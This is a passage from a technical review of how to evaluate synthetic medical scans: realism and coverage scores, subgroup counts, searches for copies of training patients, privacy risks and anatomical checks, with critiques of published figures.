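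Balls can also be so large that they hide poor image quality. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, damaged 5,000 photographs until the faults were clearly visible and compared them with the originals. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 and coverage at 0.99 or above. The team proposes measuring the distance from each generated image to its nearest real one, and from each real image to its nearest generated one. Both distances grew steadily with the damage. However, they have no upper limit, and the distance from real to generated images shrinks as the generated set grows, so they also need equal set sizes and a real-to-real baseline.

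Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of realism and variety scores, including all those in the table above, with 14 kinds of simple simulated test. Every score failed many of them, and dataset size still affected many scores at around 10,000 samples. The researchers conclude that none of the scores can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, though they can help to compare generators.

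### Alpha-precision and beta-recall

Ordinary precision treats a typical scan and an unusual one alike, as long as both fall inside a real ball. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, take typicality into account. Alpha-precision is the share of synthetic scans that fall in the smallest region containing a fraction α of the real ones:

$$P_\alpha=\mathbb{P}\left(y\in S_{\text{real}}^{\alpha}\right)$$

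That region comes from a network trained to pack the features of the real scans into a sphere, with typical scans near the centre and unusual ones near the edge. For α = 0.5, the region is the inner sphere that holds half of the real scans. Beta-recall reverses the comparison. It keeps the fraction β of synthetic scans closest to the centre of their own set, then measures the share of real scans that have at least one of these within their k-neighbour radius.

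For a perfect generator, $P_\alpha$ equals α at every level. In an invented example, a generator makes only average-looking chests, and 90% of them fall in the region that holds the most typical half of the real scans. $P_{0.5}$ is then 0.9 instead of 0.5, which reveals the lack of unusual patients, while ordinary precision could still be 100%. Developers usually report one figure for the whole curve:

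$$IP_\alpha=1-2\int_0^1\left|P_\alpha-\alpha\right|\,d\alpha$$

Alaa's team tested this on tabular records of COVID-19 patients in Brazil, not on images. A model trained to predict deaths using records from the generator with the best ordinary precision scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on records from the generator with the best integrated alpha-precision scored 0.79.

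The integrated score has a theoretical maximum of 1, but Räisä's team found that with 64 features the best achievable value was about 0.5. The names are also ambiguous, because Nishankar and colleagues use "α-precision" and "β-recall" for ordinary precision and recall, the share of scans inside k-neighbour balls. An evaluator has to check the formula before comparing figures from two papers.

### M3-Score: three scores for brain MRI

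*M3-Score*, which Nishankar and colleagues published in September 2026, reports realism, possible copying and coverage separately. All three scores use features from RadioDINO, the network trained on medical images, but from different depths among its 12 processing blocks. The researchers fixed the depths in advance without tuning them.

- Fidelity is the MMD² between real and synthetic features at block 12, the last one.
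- The memorisation rate, at block 9, is the share of synthetic scans that lie closer to a real scan than the median distance between a real scan and its nearest real neighbour.
- Coverage, at block 4, is the score of Naeem's team with k = 5. Early blocks keep more information about shape and layout.

The reference set was 500 FLAIR slices from different brain tumour patients. The researchers compared it with other sets of 500 slices.

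| Set compared with the reference | MMD² | Memorisation rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real slices from other patients | 0 | 0.478 | 0.970 |
| Diffusion model trained on FLAIR | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.384 |
| Weaker generator trained on T1 | 0.216 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Synthetic chest CT | 0.398 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's abstract wrongly attributes the diffusion model's MMD² and 38% coverage to the real slices. The detailed results, the discussion and the 97% coverage that the formula predicts for real slices all support the table. The abstract also gives 0.255 as the factor by which FID varied across sample sizes, but the results give 2.52.

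The diffusion model had the best MMD² of the synthetic sets, and its slices were hard to tell from real ones by eye, yet it covered only 38% of the reference, even though its training data included the reference patients. This doesn't mean that 62% of the kinds of patient were missing. If every synthetic slice had slightly wrong texture, many would fall outside the balls around the real slices even if all kinds of patient were present. The T1 generator's near-zero coverage, for example, is largely due to the different contrast of T1 and FLAIR, and is little evidence of how varied its brains are. Low coverage is a reason to look for missing cases, but the score can't be used to identify them.

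Nishankar's team takes the diffusion model's memorisation rate of 0.010 to mean that almost none of its slices were near-copies. The low rate also means that the synthetic slices lie unusually far from real ones. Real slices from other patients, which cannot be copies, scored 0.478, close to the 0.5 expected of any set from the same population.

To test how recall and coverage respond when a generator loses variety, the team then removed up to 80% of the synthetic slices. Recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308, while coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152. Recall rose because the remaining slices were farther apart, which enlarged the balls used to compute it. The researchers call this mode dropping, but they removed slices at random, not by type of case, so the test mainly shows the effect of having fewer slices. That effect also explains the fall in coverage. By the formula, even a perfect generator's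 coverage of 500 real slices would drop from 97% with 500 synthetic slices to 60% with 100. Tests that remove whole types of case are better evidence of how a score responds to mode dropping.

Copying real slices raises the coverage score. When the researchers replaced 50 of the 500 synthetic slices with near-copies of real ones, coverage rose from 0.384 to 0.674, so the 50 copies covered 145 additional real slices. With 250 copies, it reached 0.982. A high coverage score is therefore reassuring only if a separate search finds few copies.

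### What a feature-based score leaves out

None of these scores uses information about who the patients are or what diseases they have. A real emphysema scan counts as covered if any synthetic scan lies within its radius, and even a scan of healthy lungs can do so if the network gives the two similar features. Even if every scan of a disease found in 1 patient in 200 counted as uncovered, coverage would fall by only half a percentage point.

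Small lesions are even harder for coverage scores to detect. All the scores that Räisä's team tested failed to detect a large difference in one feature among many identical ones. To see roughly why, suppose a scan has 384 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The typical distance between two patients is then about √768, or 27.7. If one feature responds to a nodule and shifts by three standard deviations, the distance grows to √777, or 27.9. This 0.6% change will rarely move a scan out of a nearest-neighbour ball. A real network might also have no feature that responds to the nodule.

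Alaa's team suggested that their scores might help show how well synthetic data represent patient subgroups, but left this for later work. A more direct method is to count how often each subgroup appears in the synthetic data.

### Counting subgroups directly

Before looking at any synthetic scans, the evaluator lists the groups that matter for the intended use. For a lung nodule detector, these might be nodule sizes and types, emphysema and scarring, age bands, sex and scanner settings. The list also includes combinations, because a set can contain enough women and enough small nodules but no women with small nodules. The evaluator then counts the reference patients in each group from their medical records, and the synthetic scans in each group from the images themselves.

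A team that counts the labels it requested from the generator, instead of checking the images, could report a perfect balance of ages that the images do not have. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, requested chest CT slices of patients of a given sex, age and COVID-19 status. Separate classifiers judged that about 85% of the slices matched the requested sex, but only 33% to 37% matched the requested age group, where random guessing among the five groups would give 20%. Some of the mismatches may be classifier errors, so such figures should be reported with the classifier's accuracy on real scans.

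Discarding scans that don't match the requested patient characteristics changes the mix of patients again. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), researchers kept a synthetic chest X-ray only if classifiers confirmed the requested sex, race and age. No image passed for 9.4% of requests, nearly always because of the race check. Evaluators should therefore count the scans that remain after filtering.

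For findings such as emphysema, a program can label thousands of scans, but its errors matter most when a condition is rare. The evaluator first measures its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of unaffected patients it correctly clears) on held-out patients, then corrects the count:

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{flagged share}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

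In a hypothetical example, an emphysema detector with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 96% flags 38 of 1,000 synthetic chest CTs. It would flag about 40 even if none showed emphysema, so the estimated share of scans with emphysema, corrected for detector errors, is zero. This correction assumes that the detector is as accurate on synthetic scans as on real ones, but unusual texture in the synthetic scans could make it less accurate. A radiologist should therefore review the flagged scans and a random sample of the others.

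The table below shows invented results for 400 reference patients and 1,000 synthetic scans after this review. The synthetic set could still score 95% on coverage.

| Group | Reference patients | Synthetic scans | Synthetic share ÷ real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 180 (45%) | 460 (46%) | 1.02 |
| Aged 75 or over | 60 (15%) | 40 (4%) | 0.27 |
| Emphysema | 20 (5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Nodule under 6 mm | 48 (12%) | 30 (3%) | 0.25 |
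| Sharp image reconstruction | 100 (25%) | 240 (24%) | 0.96 |
| Women aged 75 or over with a nodule under 6 mm | 4 (1%) | 0 | 0 |

The generator leaves out emphysema and produces too few scans of old patients and of small nodules. If none of n scans show a condition, its true share is probably below 3/n, which here is 0.3%, far less than the 5% among real patients. The last row is less certain because four patients out of 400 are compatible with a true share of about 0.3% to 2.5%, so the evaluator would need more real patients before concluding that the generator omits this group. The evaluator also needs enough synthetic scans, because a generator that correctly produces a condition in 1% of its scans has a 37% chance of showing none in the first 100 and a 5% chance in the first 300.

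Real datasets contain few patients with rare combinations of characteristics. In *CompDiff*, a study of chest X-rays, the real test set had only 6 to 47 images for each of the rarest combinations of sex, race and age. Estimates from small groups can also be misleading. For one group, a classifier's accuracy score was 0.878 on 51 real images, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.93, but its score on a separate set of 211 images was 0.783, which is outside that interval. If a reference group is that small, the evaluator should report the number of patients and not just a ratio.

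A synthetic scan doesn't come from a scanner, so the evaluator has to judge scanner coverage from the images. One way is to count the synthetic scans by properties that depend on the scanner and its settings, such as slice thickness and noise texture. Another is to train a classifier on real scans to identify which scanner's images each synthetic scan most resembles.

Some synthetic sets are meant to have different proportions from the real data. A team that generates scans to make up for a shortage of small nodules, for example, wants a larger share of them than the reference set has. It should decide the intended shares beforehand and compare the counts with those.

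### Patients outside the reference set

Coverage, recall and subgroup ratios all depend on the reference set. When the generator is perfect, expected coverage depends only on the sizes of the two sets and k. A generator that perfectly reproduces scans of healthy smokers from one machine will therefore cover about 97% of a reference set of those scans, even if it never produces a scan of a child, of a patient with pneumonia or from another manufacturer's machine.

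FID can also be misleadingly good when the reference images vary little. Kynkäänniemi's team found that a generator of everyday photographs had good FIDs for lemons and broccoli despite very low recall. Photographs of lemons do not vary much, so missing most of that variation barely increased the FID.

The reference set for *M3-Score* included 500 patients from several hospitals, but all had brain tumours, and every slice came from the same range of 31 positions in the head and the same MRI sequence. The results therefore give no information about healthy brains, strokes, the lowest part of the brain or T1 scans. The convex-hull coverage in the US Food and Drug Administration's evaluation toolkit has the same limitation, because it also uses a reference set.

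A hospital should therefore first make the subgroup table for the reference set and compare it with the records of the patients it expects to treat. If 8% of its patients have had part of a lung removed and the reference set includes none, it needs to add real scans of such patients before calculating coverage. If it can't obtain any, it has no evidence that the synthetic scans represent those patients.

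## Finding copies of training patients

The usual scores for realism and variety cannot show whether a generator is reproducing its training scans, and copies can even improve FID and coverage. Finding copies requires comparing the synthetic scans with the training scans. Outside buyers rarely have the training scans, so the developer has to make the comparison or let an independent evaluator do it.

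### Why generators copy

A diffusion network that learns to predict noise is also learning to estimate the clean latent behind a noisy one. If the training set has latents $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(n)}$, the estimate with the lowest possible training error is

$$\hat z_0(z_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,z^{(i)},\qquad w_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z^{(i)}\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

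The formula gives an average of the training latents, weighted towards those closest to the noisy one. In an invented example, the two training latents are the single numbers 0 and 2, and the noisy value is 0.6. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the latent at 0 gets 86% of the weight. When the standard deviation is 0.1, that latent gets almost all the weight. A network that followed the formula exactly would therefore always end up producing a copy of a training scan.

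Real networks make new scans because they fall short of this ideal, and anything that brings them closer to it makes copying more likely. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) lists small training sets, repeated scans, large networks, long training and text prompts unique to one image as risk factors.

### What copies cost

Brain folds are so distinctive that researchers have matched MRI scans to individuals with 100% accuracy, according to Scardace's team. Removing names from the files doesn't change the anatomy. In *MirrorNet*, Simkó (2026) reconstructed a recognisable likeness of patients from scans the model had not trained on, although the reported average error doesn't show how often a stranger could pick out the right person. Someone who already has one scan of a patient could look for a match in a synthetic set and learn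 that the patient's data went into it. If the set includes diagnosis labels, the match may also reveal the diagnosis.

Copies also add little information. If a team adds 1,000 synthetic scans to its training set and 600 are copies, it gains at most 400 new cases and gives extra weight to some old ones.

If a company trains a nodule detector on a public collection, and a regulator tests it on scans from a generator trained on the same collection, some test scans may be copies of the detector's training scans. These copies would inflate the detector's score, as happens when slices from one patient appear in both the training and test sets.

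### How to search for copies

Comparing voxels directly works poorly, because rotating a scan by a few degrees changes most of its voxels. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, instead trained a network to recognise the same scan after small changes. The training program flips or rotates each scan or alters its contrast, and the network turns every version into a short list of numbers called an embedding, with 32 numbers for a 3D scan. For a scan with embedding $e_i$ and an altered version $e_i'$, the program minimises

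$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{e^{s(e_i,e_i')/T}}{\sum_{j\neq i}e^{s(e_i,e_j)/T}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings, $T$ is a constant, and the sum covers all other embeddings in the batch, including $e_i'$. The loss is small only if a scan is much closer to its altered version than to any other patient's scan.

For each training scan, the program then finds the most similar synthetic scan and the most similar held-out scan. Held-out scans come from other people, so they can't be copies, and their similarities show how alike scans of two different people can be. Dar's team set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these similarities, so about 5% of training scans have a held-out match above it.

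An invented example has 20 training patients, 20 held-out patients and 20 synthetic scans. The similarity between a training patient and the nearest held-out patient is between 0.30 and 0.55 for 18 of the training patients, and 0.58 and 0.71 for the other two. The threshold is 0.58, which only one of these 20 similarities exceeds. Five training patients have a synthetic scan above the threshold, with similarities of 0.60, 0.64, 0.72, 0.93 and 0.97, and four more have one between 0.50 and 0.58.

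A radiologist now inspects the pairs, comparing details that differ between people, such as how vessels branch. The scans at 0.93 and 0.97 are exact copies. The one at 0.72 also counts as a copy, although it is a mirror image of the patient with one small vessel missing. The others share only a general body shape with the training patient.

| Threshold | Training patients flagged | Copies found, of 3 | False alarms |
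|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.58 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The right threshold for flagging a copy depends on the use. A hospital about to publish scans should accept more false alarms than a researcher who only wants to estimate how often a generator copies.

The held-out and synthetic sets should be the same size, because the nearest of many scans is closer than the nearest of a few. With 80 unrelated synthetic scans instead of 20, the share of training patients flagged by chance could rise from 5% to about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). The held-out patients must also come from the same source as the training patients. Patients from another hospital with a different scanner will look less like the training patients, so the threshold will be too low and the search will flag ordinary scans.

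### How often latent diffusion models copy

Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis*, found by visual inspection that a generator had reproduced 59% of its 242 coronary CT training volumes. Some of the knee MRI copies were mirror images of the training scans. The 2025 study covered more kinds of scan and generated as many synthetic scans as there were training scans. The ranges in the table come from two latent diffusion models, only one of which was trained on X-rays.

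| Training scans | Number | Training scans reproduced | Synthetic scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT (small cubes around plaques) | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

The averages were 37.2% of training scans and 68.7% of synthetic scans. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in August 2025, gives the same figures.

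For coronary CT and knee MRI, the synthetic set was about four times the size of the held-out set, so chance alone could account for flags on up to about 19% of training scans. The observed shares are more than twice that. Checks by two experts also support the main finding. Of 100 randomly chosen flagged scans from the coronary, brain and chest sets, one expert rejected ten as copies and the other eight. They disagreed more about how exact the copies were. Of 25 brain scans, one expert called none exact and the other 12. Typical differences were missing small vessels and blurred tissue boundaries, which would not necessarily stop someone from recognising the patient.

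The paper's results are less clear than its abstract, which describes latent diffusion models as more prone to copying than other generators. A transformer that works on compressed scans, as latent diffusion models do, reproduced 50% of the coronary, 58% of the knee and 40% of the brain training scans, more than either diffusion model each time. GANs copied much less, though the one for 3D scans made unrealistic images. On chest X-rays, a GAN with reasonable image quality had only 3% of training images flagged as copied, which is within the range of false alarms.

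The network reproduced a smaller share of its training scans when the training set was larger, especially when the total number of training steps stayed the same, so that it trained on each scan fewer times.

| Training set | Reproduced, same number of passes through the data | Reproduced, same total training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 X-rays | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| 10,000 X-rays | 33.2% | 11.2% |
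| 20,000 X-rays | 17.7% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 brain MRI | 14.3% | 28.4% |
| 2,000 brain MRI | 12.8% | 8.6% |
| 5,000 brain MRI | 7.4% | 4.2% |

The lowest percentages may not reflect copying. When Dar and colleagues ran the search on X-rays that were not used to train the generator, it flagged 5.9% of them against 10,000 synthetic images and 9.5% against 20,000. The 5.7% in the table is below both rates. A smaller percentage can also represent more people. With the same number of passes, the number of reproduced X-rays rose from about 2,700 to 3,500 as the training set grew from 5,000 to 20,000, even as the percentage fell.

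Longer training increased copying on every dataset, but FID did not detect the increase. On X-rays, FID stopped improving after about 33,000 steps while the number of reproduced images kept rising, so training well past that point exposes more patients.

### DeepSSIM and other detectors

SSIM detects copies well on brain MRI, but it is slow and works only if the two images line up exactly. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSSIM, a neural network trained to predict SSIM. During training, the program aligns a real and a synthetic slice, computes their SSIM, and adjusts the network so that the similarity of its embeddings of the two slices matches that score. Training also uses flipped, rotated and contrast-altered versions of the slices, so the network learns to predict the score without alignment. DeepSSIM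 compared 145 million pairs in about a minute, while SSIM took ten hours on the same graphics card.

To get enough copies for a test, the team trained a generator to memorise its training slices by repeating each one up to 15 times and giving each a unique text prompt that included the subject's ID. Three experts then sorted 13,170 pairs of real and synthetic slices into duplicate, similar and different. The team's 2026 follow-up introduced an improved network, DeepSSIM++, and a new test of 8,780 pairs with revised labels. The table gives the F1 score, out of 100, averaged over the three categories. F1 combines the share of a category's pairs that a detector finds with the share of its labels for that category that are correct.

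| Detector | 2025, aligned | 2025, misaligned | 2026, aligned | 2026, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 100.0 | 30.3 | 93.9 | 29.5 |
| Method of Dar and colleagues | 26.0 | 25.5 | 28.9 | 28.6 |
| SemDeDup, built to find duplicates in training data | 25.4 | 26.3 | 29.5 | 36.4 |
| DeepSSIM | 81.6 | 81.0 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| DeepSSIM++ | – | – | 84.8 | 81.4 |

DeepSSIM's advantage on misaligned pairs held up in both tests, but the 2025 figures overstate its performance. SSIM agreed with the experts almost perfectly, which is hard to believe if they judged independently, and DeepSSIM is designed to imitate SSIM. Dar's method has only two categories, so it scored zero on the third and could not have scored above 67. It also found only about 2% of the duplicates, compared with 81% to 100% of copies in its developers' tests. Part of that gap may come from how Scardace's team prepared the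 slices. They removed the skulls and aligned all the brains to a template, which makes different people's scans look more alike and so raises a threshold based on comparing them.

These results depended heavily on the thresholds used. UMS, a detector designed for photographs, scored 30 on aligned pairs in 2025. In 2026, the version of UMS that compares pixels directly scored 82 after the team tuned its thresholds on the new data, but only 3 with its published thresholds. DeepSSIM's score fell from 68 to 41 with its own published thresholds. Scardace and colleagues advise recalibrating for each new dataset. Both tests used one slice from the middle of each brain, so they provide little evidence about whole volumes or chest CT.

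On misaligned pairs, DeepSSIM++ found 58% of the exact duplicates and was right in 70% of the cases it called exact. The original DeepSSIM found 83% but was right only 31% of the time. A developer who uses DeepSSIM++ to clean a set before release should discard the near-duplicates too, since some exact copies will be among them.

### Making copies rarer

Flipping and slightly rotating the training scans reduces repetition in the training data. In Dar's experiments, this cut the share of X-rays reproduced from 33% to 5.6%, about the false-alarm rate. It cut the share of brain scans from 31% to 6%, but also led to some unrealistic brain images. For coronary CT, with only 242 training volumes, the share fell only from 41% to 36%. Using a smaller network reduced the share to 5.1% for X-rays but did not help for coronary CT.

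Differentially private training limits how much any single training example can change the network by capping the example's effect on each update and adding random noise. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which a Georgia Tech team tried this method. Entrants trained on 10,000 lung CT slices and submitted 5,000 synthetic ones. The organisers flagged 1,790 slices from the team's ordinary generator as possible copies, and 489 to 679 from each of its five private versions, four of which also filtered the output. The private generator without filtering had a slightly better FID than the ordinary one (0.329 against 0.339).

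However, the mathematical guarantee was weak. With the team's settings, adding or removing one slice could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 280. The guarantee covers only single slices because the organisers supplied no patient identifiers. The 149 training patients contributed about 67 slices each, so the protection for a whole patient is far weaker.

The organisers also tried to measure whether synthetic slices could identify patients. They matched each synthetic slice to the training patient it most resembled and counted the patients with at least one match. The Georgia Tech entries matched 97% to 100% of patients, with or without private training. Andrei and colleagues first treat this as a serious leak, then suggest that it may only show good coverage of the patients' anatomy. Their doubt is justified because, with 5,000 slices and 149 patients, each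 patient gets 34 matches on average, so a set of real scans from strangers would probably also match nearly everyone. The measure can't show whether slices identify patients without a comparison with held-out patients.

Developers can also reject suspicious scans as they generate them. Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, encoded real CT slices as lists of 512 numbers and sampled new lists from a smoothed version of their distribution, which amounts to picking one real list at random and adding noise. Every synthetic slice therefore starts from a particular patient, so the team rejected lists that were too close to a real one. A search of 38,000 synthetic slices then found no direct copies. If a developer filters and checks scans with the same detector, the check will always find no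 copies, so the final check needs a different detector.

### What a clean search leaves open

Finding no copies among 38,000 slices with a detector that misses none suggests that fewer than about 1 in 12,700 slices is a copy. If the detector misses a fifth of copies, that upper limit rises to about 1 in 10,000, so a release of 100,000 slices could contain about ten copies. Thalhammer's team says its safeguards are not a formal privacy guarantee.

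A poorly trained detector can also miss copies. Dar's team searched the same synthetic X-rays with detectors that differed only in training batch size. The detector trained on batches of 32 images found copies of 11% of the training images, and the one trained on batches of 64 found copies of 33%. Before trusting a search that finds no copies, an evaluator should add known copies to the synthetic images, including rotated and slightly altered ones, and check that the detector finds them.

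Finding no copies in a set of synthetic scans doesn't show that the generator is safe to release, because anyone who has it can generate more. When Dar's team increased the number of synthetic X-rays from 5,000 to 20,000, the share flagged as copies stayed at about 54%, but the share of training images reproduced rose from 21% to 46%. Some of that rise comes from synthetic images wrongly flagged as copies.

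Patients' privacy can also be at risk when no synthetic image copies their scans. In a membership attack, someone who already has a patient's scan tries to work out whether it was in the training set. Entrants in the 2026 competition attempted this for 2,140 real lung slices, using 10,000 images from a GAN. None did better than chance, although one team's method had worked almost perfectly on the practice data. The organisers could not tell whether the GAN's images revealed little about its training data or the attacks were too weak.

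Average results can hide the patients at greatest risk. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) studied membership attacks on medical AI models, though not on image generators, and found that patients from underrepresented groups may face a much higher risk. Imperial College London warns that standard privacy evaluations can overlook these patients. An evaluator should therefore report copies by patient group as well as overall.

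Removing copies doesn't settle whether a hospital may legally share the remaining synthetic scans. *Enabling PSO-Secure Synthetic Data Sharing Using Diversity-Aware Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that filters based on re-identification leave the legal questions unaddressed. Filtering may also disproportionately remove rare cases, which Dar's team suspects generators memorise more readily. Dombrowski and Kainz, in *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?*, treat privacy and fair coverage of patient groups as goals that developers have to balance.

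## Checking anatomy, intensities and lesions

Evaluators can directly check whether a synthetic patient has a liver of normal size, bone of normal density and the tumour that the user requested, with programs that researchers already use on real scans. FID, coverage and searches for copies don't test these things.

### Organ volumes

Evaluators first run one segmentation program, which labels every voxel by organ, on both the synthetic scans and the reference set. TotalSegmentator is a common choice for CT, and SynthSeg or FastSurfer for brain MRI. They then compare the volumes of each organ in the two sets. *Generating Novel Brain Morphology by Deforming Learned Templates* (2025) uses Cohen's d, the gap between the average volumes divided by their pooled standard deviation:

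$$d=\frac{|\bar x_1-\bar x_2|}{s}$$

Comparing averages with d can miss a lack of variety. Suppose real livers average 1,500 ml with a standard deviation of 300 ml, and synthetic livers have the same average but a standard deviation of 213 ml. Then d is 0, but if the volumes follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of the real livers exceed 2,100 ml and only 0.24% of the synthetic ones do. The synthetic set therefore has about a tenth as many enlarged livers as it should.

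Real generators can narrow the spread as much as in this invented example. *MedForj* (2025) compares the volumes of six brain structures in real and synthetic MRI. For two types of generator, the standard deviation of volume was less than 0.9 times the real one for all six structures, and as little as 0.71 times. On a score that compares the segmented volumes jointly, even the closest synthetic set was 6.4 times as far from the real scans as two real sets were from each other.

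If the generator follows an organ mask, the evaluator can also check whether each organ is in the position shown in the mask. The usual score is Dice, which is twice the volume that two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes. *seg2med* (2025) used it to compare TotalSegmentator's outlines on real abdominal CTs from 58 patients and on synthetic CTs made from those patients' organ masks. The average Dice was above 0.90 for 11 of 59 organs and above 0.80 for 34. Dice also depends on organ size. For example, reducing a sphere's radius by 1 mm gives a Dice of 0.98 with the original sphere if it is as big as a liver, but 0.68 if it is 10 mm wide. Each organ therefore needs its own baseline, such as the Dice between two real scans of the same patient.

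Killeen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling*, built a generator that makes a whole-body CT and its organ map together. The Dice score between the map and TotalSegmentator's outlines of the same CT was 0.727. They also report correlations between real and synthetic scans of 0.911 for organ volumes and 0.956 for organ positions. But correlations don't reveal consistent errors, so the volume correlation could be perfect even if every synthetic organ were 20% too large.

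### Tissue values

After labelling the organs, the evaluator can compare voxel values within each one, leaving out the outermost voxels, where tissues blend. On CT, the reference scans must match the synthetic ones in their use of contrast dye, because dye can raise the liver from about 55 HU to over 100. On MRI, a ratio between two tissues is safer than a raw value. In an invented example, grey matter on real T1 scans is 0.68 to 0.76 times as bright as white matter. A synthetic set that averages 0.85 has too little contrast at the boundary between them, which would mislead programs that measure cortical thickness.

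Danese and colleagues compared histograms instead of averages. They used FastSurfer to divide 500 synthetic and 500 real brains, covering the same ages, into 95 regions. For each region, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and synthetic histograms, which is 0 if they match, and then averaged the 95 values. An error in one small region hardly changes this average, so the worst regions should be reported separately.

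Tissue values can also show whether a scan matches the patient that the user requested. Killeen and colleagues used bone density, which falls with age, and reported an average gap of 0.608 "standard deviations" between real and synthetic scans. But their formula divides the gap by its standard error, so the same gap would score twice as high with four times as many scans. The value therefore doesn't measure how far apart the bone densities are.

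Organ averages also hide errors at borders. Lee, Ayan and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic CT artifacts in MR‐only brain radiotherapy*, reviewed 25 CTs that commercial software had made from brain MRI. In 16 of them, the software assigned wrong values where bone, soft tissue and air meet. It filled air spaces near the sinuses with bone or made the skull too faint, and in the examples shown, the radiation dose covered the tumour less well. In two of the five patients who had undergone surgery, it showed bone near the operation as air and the metal meshes as bone. The software uses an atlas of normal anatomy rather than a generative model, but generative models face the same difficulty because bone and air both look dark on MRI.

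Comparing a translated CT with a real one voxel by voxel locates such errors, but the real CT is not a perfect reference. *TotalSynth* (2026) cautions that its reference CTs were aligned to the source scans by computer, so its scores measure agreement with the aligned CT and not with the patient's true anatomy.

### Anatomical rules

Some faults are easier to state as rules, such as a windpipe that reaches only one lung. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fidelity*, count such faults with the constraint violation rate, one part of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) toolkit for synthetic images:

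$$\text{CVR}=\frac{\text{number of scans that break at least one rule}}{\text{number of scans}}$$

A scan that breaks several rules counts only once. For head CT, the researchers suggest limits on skull geometry and on the size and shape of lesions.

The table shows invented results for 500 synthetic chest CTs and 500 real ones from held-out patients.

| Rule | Synthetic scans that break it | Real scans that break it |
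|---|---|---|
| The airway reaches both lungs | 12 | 2 |
| Both sides have the same number of ribs | 20 | 6 |
| Lung tissue averages between −950 and −650 HU | 9 | 4 |
| At least one rule broken | 33 (6.6%) | 11 (2.2%) |

The synthetic column adds up to 41, but only 33 scans break a rule, because eight of them break two each. Real scans also break rules because of surgery, disease or segmentation errors. One man in Killeen and colleagues' training data, for instance, had lost his right leg. The synthetic rate of 6.6% should therefore be compared with the real rate of 2.2%, not with zero.

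The toolkit often counts a violation when a measurement falls outside the range found in real data. Kahaki and colleagues report violation rates of about 1% to 5% for individual features of synthetic pathology images, and argue against universal pass marks. These rates also need to be compared with the rate for new real patients. If the range comes from 100 real patients, another real patient has a 2 in 101 chance of falling outside it on any one feature. With 20 independent features, about a third of real patients would have at least one violation.

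Because no one can write a rule for every deformity, Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues (2025), also at the FDA, trained a program on the outlines of real breasts in mammograms in *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts*. The program follows each outline, records how sharply its direction changes, and summarises the changes in a short list of numbers. An isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random, then scores each synthetic image by how few splits it takes to separate its shape from the rest. In two synthetic sets with FIDs of 22 and 43, typical for synthetic mammograms, the program found images with several nipples or badly malformed outlines.

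Three imaging scientists then picked the more misshapen image from each of a series of pairs. They chose images from the program's worst 1% in 66% and 68% of comparisons, against 37% and 39% for images from the most normal 90%. The team reports that the program separated misshapen images from normal ones with scores of 0.97 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores come from only 30 images per set, a third of them from the worst 1%, so accuracy on a whole set is probably lower. The estimate that the program finds faulty images 14 times faster than random checks is also unreliable, because it treats the share of comparisons in which the scientists picked an image as the share of images with faults, although an average image gets picked half the time.

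The researchers expect the method to work for organs on CT but tested it only on mammograms. When they ran the program on real patients' images, the most unusual ones included breasts with missing nipples or surgical scars. Deleting every flagged image could therefore remove the rare cases most needed in a synthetic set.

### Whether the requested lesion is there

If a mask specifies where the generator should draw a lesion, the evaluator should check that the lesion exists, that it has the right position and size, and that a detector can find it. To check that it exists, the evaluator compares voxel values inside the mask with those just outside. For example, a solid 8 mm nodule might average 20 HU in the real scan. If the voxels inside its mask average −830 HU in the synthetic scan and the surrounding lung averages −850 HU, the generator left the nodule out. To check position and size,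 the evaluator has a program outline the lesion without access to the mask, then compares the outline with the mask. Small differences in width matter because a 6 mm nodule has only 42% of the volume of an 8 mm one.

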